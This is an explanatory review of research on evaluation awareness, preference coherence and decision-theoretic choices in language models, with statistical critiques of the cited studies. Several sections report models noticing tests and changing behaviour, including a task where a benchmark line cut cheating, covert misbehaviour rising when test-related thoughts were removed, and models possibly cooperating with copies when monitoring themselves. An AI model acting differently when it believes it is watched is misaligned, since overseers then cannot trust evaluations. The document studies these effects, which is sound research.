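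The main trend is probably based on ten models, although the abstract gives 15 from four families. The paper names only ten models in those families: five Gemma 3 models from Google, two Phi-3 models from Microsoft, two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, and one GPT-OSS model from OpenAI. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested several of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models but left them out of the main analysis. Five Qwen models would bring the total to 15.

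Ten models from four families provide very little information about how evaluation awareness scales within a family. GPT-OSS has only one size, so it has no slope. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 have two sizes each, which a straight line would fit whatever the true trend. Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to reveal a bend, and its largest model, with 27 billion parameters, departed from the pattern of the others. Size and family are also confounded at both ends of the range. Every model below 3 billion parameters is a Gemma, and the only one above 27 billion is a Llama, so the pooled slope partly reflects differences between Google's small models and Meta's large one.

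The Qwen models did not become more test-aware with size. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded them because the signal was strongest at unusual depths in the network and because earlier work had found signs of contamination, or test material in Qwen's training data. Contamination would be a good reason if it affected this dataset. But unusual depth is a result of the experiment, and excluding a family because of its results makes the remaining families look more alike than they are. They also applied the depth criterion unevenly. The signal was strongest at layer 2 in Qwen 2.5 32B and at layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B, and they noted the similarity but kept the Gemma model.

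The signal also depends on the chat template, the fixed text and markers that surround a user's message. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried three templates on the same model, GPT-OSS 20B, the default gave a much stronger signal than the other two. Developers write their own templates, so models of the same size from different families can also differ for this reason.

### More sizes within each family

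Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Depth in the table below is the position of the layer with the highest AUROC, from near 0 (first layer) to 1 (last layer). The last column gives each model's accuracy when asked directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from deployment. Guessing would score 0.5.

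| Model | Highest AUROC | Depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
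| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

In Qwen 2.5, the signal strengthens up to 3 billion parameters, drops at 7 billion and then partly recovers. In Gemma 2, it weakens at each step. A pooled trend through all 11 models would slope downwards, with a correlation of about −0.55 between AUROC and the logarithm of size. That figure depends heavily on the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma, so the downward trend is no more reliable as a scaling law than the power law it contradicts.

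Some of these differences could be chance. With 200 prompts in each group, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of

√((200 + 200 + 1) / (12 · 200 · 200)) ≈ 0.029

which makes the standard deviation of a difference between two models about 0.041 if their errors are independent. The drop from Qwen 3B to 7B is 0.102, about two and a half times as large. The fall across Gemma 2 is 0.170, about four times as large. The recovery from Qwen 7B to 14B, at 0.064, could well be noise.

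Manek also checked whether contamination explained the Qwen results. Earlier evidence of contamination in Qwen came from mathematics benchmarks, so he ran two checks on the awareness prompts. He first gave each model the first 60% of a question and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. The overlap was low for every model, between 0.114 and 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no meaningful difference between the families. He then compared how well each model predicted the awareness prompts and similar prompts from the same benchmark. Memorised text should be easier to predict, but all 11 models predicted the awareness prompts less well. These checks make simple memorisation unlikely, but they cannot rule out that a model was trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general, which would be an effect of the pretraining mix.

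Manek's study is a small, single-author workshop paper, and it does not repeat the original measurement on the same models. Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, whereas the main trend used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both studies, and the results for it agree. Neither study found a steady rise, and both placed the 32-billion-parameter model's strongest signal at about the second layer. The studies also measured signal strength differently. Manek recorded the highest AUROC, while Chaudhary and colleagues recorded the greatest distance from 0.5. If a large model's strongest layer ranked the prompts in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.2 for example, Chaudhary and colleagues would have counted it as a strong signal and Manek would have missed it.

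Even the fall within Gemma 2 may not be an effect of size. Google trained the two smaller models by distillation and the 27-billion-parameter model from scratch, according to its technical report, so the training method changes along with the number of parameters. Manek acknowledges that architecture, training data and post-training also vary in his comparisons between families. His results are enough to reject a power law that holds for every family, because one exception disproves it. They don't establish whether the signal really does grow with size in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1.

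### Choosing the best of many layers

Larger models usually have more layers, which gives the researcher more chances to find a high value. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Even if every probe were useless, the best of 80 would usually score higher than the best of 18, so the method alone could produce a rising trend.

Suppose that m layers give independent chance results. The largest distance from 0.5 then has a median of 0.029·z, where z solves

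(2Φ(z) − 1)^m = 1/2

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 18 layers, z is 2.08 and the distance is 0.060. For 80 layers, z is 2.63 and the distance is 0.076. The additional layers are worth only about 0.016. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which reduces the number of independent chances, but the gain stays at roughly 0.02 or less. Manek's models differ by as much as 0.287, so this kind of luck cannot explain most of the variation. It does matter for the weakest signals. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, and its best AUROC of 0.586 is within the range that chance could produce.

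The calculation may be wrong to assume that a meaningless probe has a true AUROC of 0.5. Test prompts and ordinary requests differ in wording, so many arbitrary directions will separate them to some extent. Qwen 2.5 14B appears to be an example. Its strongest signal is at the first of its 48 layers, and Manek recorded activations before the attention operation, when the model has not yet combined information from different tokens. Each activation there depends only on its own token, so the probe direction can reflect little more than the difference between the answer letters A and B, yet it reaches an AUROC of 0.754.

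If the AUROC of arbitrary directions varies by 0.1 from layer to layer, instead of 0.029, going from 18 to 80 layers would add about 0.055. That could account for a noticeable part of a gentle trend. Researchers could test this by running the same procedure with random directions, and could remove the luck by choosing the layer on half of the prompts and reporting the AUROC on the other half. Neither paper describes doing so. Selecting the layer this way cannot explain the fall in Gemma 2, because it raises the AUROC more in models with more layers.

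### Internal signals and answers

Across the 11 models, the strength of the internal signal, measured by AUROC, is almost uncorrelated with accuracy at recognising tests when asked (about −0.09). Llama 3.2 1B has the highest AUROC in the table, but its accuracy was close to chance, and only 60% of its answers were in a usable format. Qwen 1.5B and 3B have the strongest signals in their family and did slightly worse than chance. Gemma 2 2B had a weaker signal than any of these three but was right 77% of the time.

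Manek suggests that large models may detect the test context early in processing, while small ones infer it late from surface cues. In Qwen, models whose signal peaks earlier tend to answer better, but in Gemma they tend to answer worse. The first-layer result in Qwen 14B also counts against the idea that an early peak reflects more abstract understanding. A simpler reading is that the probe and the direct question measure different markers of evaluation awareness, much as yielding to an opinion and yielding to a bare objection turned out to be different markers of sycophancy.

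Leading commercial models do much better when asked directly whether a transcript comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts through software tools. The models also labelled transcripts as tests too often. The experiment used different prompts from Manek's, so its results cannot be used to extend his table to larger models.

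### Successive releases from the leading developers

Evidence from the leading developers mostly concerns what models write or how their internal states relate to their choices, and by these measures awareness has risen from release to release. Anthropic reviews transcripts of its behavioural audits with tools that read a model's internal states, and reports the share in which the model treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI also saw more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to company documentation quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

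In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* suggested that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent responses from software tools, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. This explanation is plausible and is the best argument for a causal link. But each release also brings new training data and post-training, and comparing releases cannot separate their effects from those of capability.

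Some evidence suggests that the source of evaluation awareness differs between models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports awareness rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn attributed the experimental model's awareness to reinforcement learning for capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness, as he understood it, came mostly from the finetuning meant to align the model with its developer's intentions. If he is right, two developers could see the same rise in awareness for different reasons, and a change in either kind of training could reverse it without making the model less capable.

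Evaluation awareness has also risen in Chinese models, and much faster. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI in fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that awareness went from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months. Neo Research attributed the increase to a broad improvement in capability.

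Several developers' models shifted together, which makes an accident in one company's training a less likely explanation. But the cause may not be capability, since the developers may also have changed their training in similar ways over those months. Anthropic's test has also become popular, so newer models' pretraining data may include descriptions of it. New, unpublished scenarios would help distinguish recognition of a familiar test from a general ability to notice artificial settings.

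The level of awareness also depends on the test. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% in Neo Research's scenarios, far above the 32–43% that Anthropic reported for its later models using a different method. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that simulations built to resemble real use produced about as much awareness as real use did, while traditional tests produced much more. A developer that keeps using old tests may therefore see awareness rise partly because the tests have become easy to recognise. Counts based on what models write can also miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

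### How behaviour changes when a model notices a test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, respond to a warning or restriction. All six OpenAI models in the study behaved worse in the test than in comparable real use. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it notices a test and so look safer than it is.

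The news site Infobae gives figures comparing a test of whether models respect warnings with real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the real cases, depending on the model. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The difference seems to depend on what a model infers the test is about. When models correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. A model that expects such an attack has a reason to distrust a warning it comes across, but it fails this test if it disregards the warning.

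These two rates alone would not establish a cause, since some cases that resemble an attack may also be harder for other reasons. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed the prompt. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between releases, because the model and the task stay the same. The comparison with real use is less secure, because the researchers could only approximately match test cases to real ones. The test was still somewhat useful for ranking models, since those that scored better in it tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI.

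A simple equation shows why a trend in awareness does not give a trend in behaviour. Let d be the share of test cases in which a model notices the test, and q the share of those in which it infers the right objective. If a right inference changes the success rate by r₁ and a wrong one by r₂, the average change is

d · (q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₂)

Suppose that a right inference adds 15 points and a wrong one subtracts 25. The bracket is then 40q − 25, so noticing the test helps if more than five in eight inferences are right and harms if fewer are. A rise in d enlarges the distortion, whichever its direction, while a rise in q can reverse it. More capable models might well have higher d and q. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so its published share does not settle the matter.

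Other experiments have found that models misbehave less when they think they are being tested, as people feared. Hobbhahn reports that removing test-related thoughts from a model's reasoning made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

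peralice calls the work tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment. The added line also did more than announce a test, because it mentioned that behaviour was the thing under measurement. That may be why it had a large effect on Fable 5.2 when a bare announcement had none on the OpenAI models. The two Fable models received the same line and the same task, so the difference in their response comes from the models, but whether it comes from greater capability or from a change in Anthropic's training is unknown.

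## Coherence of preferences and errors in larger models

Coherence, unlike sycophancy, can only be measured across many answers. It may mean that a model's choices fit a single ranking, that they shift toward an option when that option improves, or that the model's mistakes repeat from one attempt to the next. Some researchers expect coherence to grow with capability, and they worry about this because a capable system that consistently pursued a wrong goal would be more dangerous than one that erred at random. Studies of this question have used different definitions of coherence and reached different conclusions.

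### Fitting a ranking to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. The model had to answer A or B. The team usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, since some models favour one letter.

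A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Models do not choose with perfect consistency, so Mazeika and colleagues let the utility of each outcome vary randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 79% of the time. The researchers estimate the means and variances from some of the comparisons and use them to predict others. A model whose preferences run in circles, with x over y, y over z and z over x, is hard to predict in this way.

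The main analysis covers 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, although the appendix lists 33. The analysis measures capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Circular preferences fell below 1% of sampled triads in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

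Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a model values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In some gambles, the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the value of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should match the weighted average over the possible Democratic winners. For these gambles, the gap between the gamble's value and the weighted average had a correlation of −67.6% with MMLU accuracy, so capability accounts for about 46% of the variation in the gap. With 23 independent models, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from roughly −37% to −85%, but the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related.

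This is good evidence of an association, but much weaker evidence that capability causes coherence. The sample runs from Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 to Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, so the more capable models often have newer pretraining data and post-training. All 33 listed models are chat models, so there are no base models to compare them with. But the list includes seven sizes each of Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2.5, enough to fit a separate trend in each family.

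The test format may be another confounder. MMLU and the preference test both ask for a lettered answer, so a small model that has trouble connecting letters with options will do badly on MMLU and express inconsistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering A as a way to express indifference, and they found that averaging over both orders of the options improved the fit. They also checked that preferences survived translation, rewording and different labels, but only in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are the least likely to have difficulty with the format.

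Two further results in the paper suggest that training affects models' preferences. More capable models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. They also finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open-ended questions on which it chose its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Finetuning can therefore change what a model prefers, and perhaps how consistently it acts on those preferences, even when its size stays the same.

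### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A fitted ranking may still contain implausible preferences. One critic noticed that the fitted utilities put some dollar amounts in the wrong order. Mazeika replied that the team had sampled only 2n·log(n) pairs for n outcomes to save computation. For 500 outcomes, that is 6,000 to 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, depending on the base of the logarithm. Mazeika added that the amounts often came out in the right order when the team tested every pair, so some of the misordering comes from the estimate rather than the model.

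*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) made this kind of ordering the main test. The team took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. A statement about a recession might become a ladder from a very deep recession to a very mild one. GPT-5.5 then judged the ladders, and the team kept the 100 out of 146 that passed every check, including one in which GPT-5.5 had to put all seven steps in the right order.

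Each step then competed with 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed in half of the trials. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and comparison statement, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve is strictly monotone, in the paper's terms, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

For example, a curve with win rates of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95 passes. If the fifth value is 0.35 instead of 0.55, the curve fails because the model chooses the fifth step slightly less often than the fourth, which is worse.

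The study tested ten models in 16 configurations, running six of them both with and without reasoning. On average, 59.5% of curves passed. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, but they failed to apply that order consistently when the alternative was an unrelated statement.

The pass rate exaggerates how often the order breaks down, because a curve passes only if all six of its steps up hold. If each step independently held with probability 0.917, a curve would pass 59.5% of the time. A flat curve also passes. This may be appropriate when the comparison statement is much better or worse than every step, but a flat curve provides no evidence that the model detected the improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate (80.1%) but the lowest share of curves with a statistically significant trend (58.0%).

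### Distillation and reasoning mode

The percentages of strictly monotone curves for the models tested in both modes were as follows.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

In both modes, coherence rises from GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's small version of the model, to the medium-sized Mini, then falls in the large Standard version. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made the smaller models more coherent, but they cite no documentation of how OpenAI trained these models.

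If they are right, the three models do not differ only in size, because Mini would have learned from the outputs of a larger model, possibly Standard itself. Distillation could plausibly raise coherence. For example, a developer might train the small model on answers that the large one reached after reasoning, or keep only the better answers, so that the small model learns from a more consistent set than the large one normally produces.

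With reasoning off, Standard scores 12.8 points lower than Mini. If D is the effect of distillation on Mini and S is the effect of the additional size of Standard, then

S − D = −12.8

Greater size may lower coherence by 12.8 points while distillation has no effect, or it may raise coherence by 10 points while distillation raises it by 22.8. The comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities. Coherence rises with size from Nano to Mini, and that difference would be more informative if OpenAI had distilled both in the same way. To separate the two effects, a developer would need to train a small model with and without the larger model's outputs and keep everything else the same.

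Reasoning mode can distort the comparison even more. If a researcher tests Nano without reasoning and Standard with it, as might happen under default settings, the larger model, Standard, scores 33.3 points higher. With the modes reversed, it scores 16.9 points lower. When both models use the same mode, Standard leads by 16.0 points without reasoning and only 0.4 with it. Reasoning also raises many capability scores, so if the models that use it in a sample are mostly the newer ones, coherence would rise with capability even if size had no effect.

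A researcher should therefore keep the mode fixed when measuring coherence and capability, and report each mode separately. A single correction for reasoning would not be enough, because the effect is 32.9 points in Nano, 4.1 in Opus and −8.8 in GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues also changed the prompt in the reasoning condition to ask for careful thought, so the gains may come partly from the instruction.

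### Two measures of coherent preference

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measure different properties. If a model always answers A and sees the options in both orders, each outcome wins half the time, so the fitted utilities cannot predict a clear preference. The model still passes every ladder test, because its seven win rates are all 0.50. Another model might prefer a deep recession to a mild one but rank all outcomes consistently. The utility function would fit its choices exactly, but the model can fail the ladder test whenever a comparison statement falls between the two recessions in its ranking.

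The fitted utility function is useful because it can cover very different outcomes, tolerates occasional mistakes, and does not require the researcher to decide in advance which outcome is better. It also has some use beyond forced choices, since the largest models gave their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. It does not show how a model reasons about a choice, for example in the puzzles of decision theory.

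The ladder test sets a higher standard than fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices, which Ajayi and colleagues argue is fairly easy. They argue that coherent values should also carry over to altered cases. This matters for predicting what a model will do in untested situations, though the requirement that no win rate ever fall is probably too strict for that purpose. In a separate analysis, position on the ladder helped to predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders, so most models respond to improvement, though unevenly.

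Ajayi and colleagues have good evidence that current models' values are not fully coherent, but this evidence does not overturn the association that Mazeika and colleagues found. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both samples, passed 60.0% of ladder curves, more than GPT-5.4 Standard did in either mode, which counts against the claim that coherence depends mainly on capability. However, GPT-5.4 is the only family that Ajayi and colleagues tested at several sizes, and those sizes may also differ in training. The clearest next step would be to apply both measures to the Qwen families that Mazeika and colleagues used.

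### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model can also be coherent in its mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether future systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting unpredictably. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. If a model chooses the same wrong option every time, all of its error is bias. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from a fixed model, and defined incoherence as the share of error due to variance:

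incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (bias² + variance)

The sums run over all questions in a set. Unlike the preference studies, this measure needs a correct answer.

To study size, Hägele and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning on. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the paper describes this last trend as noisy.

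The direction depends on which part of the error shrinks faster. If bias² falls with model size N as N^(−β) and variance as N^(−ν), then

variance / bias² ∝ N^(β − ν)

so incoherence rises when β is greater than ν. In the Qwen3 models, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. A set of mostly easy questions could therefore give the opposite trend from a set of mostly hard ones, with exactly the same models.

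Grouping the questions by reasoning length may have contributed to this pattern. Answers tend to vary more when the reasoning is long, so the hardest group may contain questions on which the largest model was especially variable, and the easiest group those on which it was especially steady. That would raise the model's incoherence in the hardest group and lower it in the easiest. Reasoning lengths correlate across the Qwen3 sizes, which reduces the concern, but an independent measure of difficulty would be safer. Distillation could also affect this series if Alibaba used it more for the smaller models.

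Incoherence rose with reasoning length in all the models and tasks in the study, including programming tasks, and did so much more consistently than with model size. On the same question, answers with more reasoning than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones but about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most models, so longer reasoning may be a sign of trouble with a question rather than its cause.

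### A larger share of a smaller error

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that an almost perfect model can still count as highly incoherent. Incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it is close to 100% if nearly all of the small remaining error is variance. Incoherence can therefore rise while the total error falls.

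A simple case shows how easily this happens. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability p. With squared error, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues tried, bias² is 2(1 − p)² and variance is 2p(1 − p). The total is 2(1 − p), so incoherence is p.

| Chance of a right answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.42 | 1.40 | 30% |
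| 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, total error falls by 86% while incoherence triples. Being right more often is enough to produce both changes, even if the model's goals stay the same.

The same arithmetic can produce a falling trend on easy questions. If two questions out of 100 have a wrong answer key, the model always fails them. When a larger model improves from 80% to 99% on the other 98, incoherence falls from about 73% to 33%, because the two consistent failures now make up most of the error. This could explain at least part of the Qwen3 pattern, though the main analysis uses a different error measure and questions with more than two options. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* likewise argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the tested models could explain some of the paper's results.

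The first essay also disputes the summary that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. In Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The essay dismisses the rising trends in Qwen3 as noise. Hägele and colleagues maintain that greater capability does not consistently reduce incoherence. That claim fits these mixed results better than a general claim in either direction.

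In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers behind the paper agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. That term does not cover how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single conversation resemble one another. The team later revised its blog post to say that the measure concerns only the relative contribution of variance to error, and a revised version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

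One experiment in the paper comes closer to isolating size. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so incoherence rose. Differences between developers and between post-training recipes cannot explain this, because the team trained every model for the same artificial task. The LessWrong essay objects that the small transformers missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were pursuing a different one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that size has a causal effect on the kind of error models make in this task, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable assistant would hold on to a wrong goal.

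## Choices in Newcomb-like problems and the influence of pretraining text

Even a model with consistent preferences needs a rule for choosing when another party has already predicted its choice. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is an example of this situation. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

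Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the player takes it. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p), so one-boxing is better whenever p is above 0.5005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the ways in which an action causes outcomes. The player can no longer affect what is in box B, so if q is the probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000 more, whatever q is.

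Language models face similar situations when they interact with copies of themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 suggests that models inclined towards EDT may cooperate with their copies even without communicating. That could make it riskier to use such a model to monitor itself.

### Separating skill from attitude

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, now known as DTBench. Epoch AI lists 537 multiple-choice questions in the current version. 407 are capability questions with correct answers, such as what causal decision theory would recommend, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 are attitude questions, which ask what the model itself would do or which view it favours. Researchers need this division to tell a model that rejects evidential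 decision theory from one that tries to follow it and makes a mistake.

Models that did better on the capability questions gave the evidential answer more often on the attitude questions. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, one-boxing also rose with scores on MMLU and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes.

A model's choice in a single problem reveals little about the decision theory behind it. The same essay describes an informal test in which seven leading models all one-boxed. When the author cut the prize in box B to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing. The author took switching as a sign that a model was not reasoning from principle, but EDT recommends the switch unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Grok 4 both assumed 99% accuracy and calculated that one-boxing was worth about $991 and two-boxing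 about $1,010, yet Grok still one-boxed while DeepSeek two-boxed.

Some attitude questions also measure things other than decision theory. In one of them, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that follows CDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the causal answer, but a model could easily give it for other reasons.

The dataset also does not reliably separate EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. Both theories recommend one-boxing. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded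 that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. This sample is small, and the model rather than an expert judged what FDT recommends, but the apparent trend towards EDT may well be a trend towards FDT.

### The trend in Claude models

In 2026, the dataset's team reported an almost perfectly linear relation between capability and the share of evidential answers in Anthropic's models. The correlation was 0.97 with the DTBench capability score and 0.95 with TextArena, a broader measure of ability. For OpenAI's models, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.44. Across all developers, the correlation with DTBench capability was 0.80. It fell only to 0.78 when Anthropic's models were excluded, so they do not account for the general trend.

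Among Anthropic's flagship models, the attitude score correlated just as strongly with release date (0.97). If two variables each correlate at 0.97 with a third in the same sample, their correlation with each other must be at least

0.97² − (1 − 0.97²) ≈ 0.88

Capability is therefore very hard to separate here from anything else that Anthropic changed steadily from one release to the next.

Three explanations are plausible. Better reasoning may lead models to the evidential answer. Newer models may have been trained on more text that favours it. Post-training may reward it, perhaps because human or model graders rate it as thoughtful or cooperative. These effects can also combine.

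### What the regression can exclude

The dataset's team tested a further possibility, that all models lean equally towards EDT and the more capable ones are simply better at working out which answer it favours. They grouped capability and attitude questions about the same scenario and fitted a logistic regression, which can be written as

logit P(evidential answer) = α + β·G + γ·L

where G is a model's general capability and L is its skill on the capability questions about that scenario. If the only difference between models were skill at applying a shared leaning, β should be zero. The team found that general capability still predicted attitude.

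This counts against the idea that better execution explains the whole trend, but it cannot separate the effects of reasoning, pretraining text and post-training. A model with a higher G may reason better in general, have been trained on more of the decision theory on LessWrong, or have had different post-training, and the equation has no separate term for any of these. The regression does make it less likely that models move towards the evidential answer only because they understand the particular scenario, which is one version of the reasoning explanation.

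Even the evidence against the execution account depends on how well the questions measure local skill. Suppose, in a linear version of the regression with all variables standardised, that true local skill determines attitude completely and that general capability correlates with it at r. If a fraction λ of the variance in measured local skill reflects true skill and the rest is noise, the coefficient on general capability will be

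r(1 − λ) / (1 − λr²)

With r = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the coefficient on general capability is 0.59 and the coefficient on measured local skill is 0.37. General capability would appear to matter more, although by assumption it has no effect of its own. Measuring local skill with a handful of questions per scenario could easily produce this much noise, so correcting for it would make the team's result more convincing.

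### Reasoning effort, recalled text and rewards

The best evidence for the reasoning explanation comes from changing how long a fixed model reasons. Anthropic varied a setting called effort and found that both understanding of decision theory and agreement with EDT rose with it. Differences in training data cannot explain this result, because the model itself did not change between runs. But the dataset's team found the relation too noisy to interpret in the most recent models, because extra effort barely improved their capability scores.

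Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to recall what it has read. In one transcript, Mythos 5 was given XOR Blackmail, a problem in which a perfect predictor sends a letter demanding money and EDT recommends paying. Mythos 5 recognised the problem from the paper that introduced FDT, recalled that the paper recommends refusing, and named refusal as the expected answer. It had reasoned through the problem, but it had also recalled the published solution and may have treated the problem as a test.

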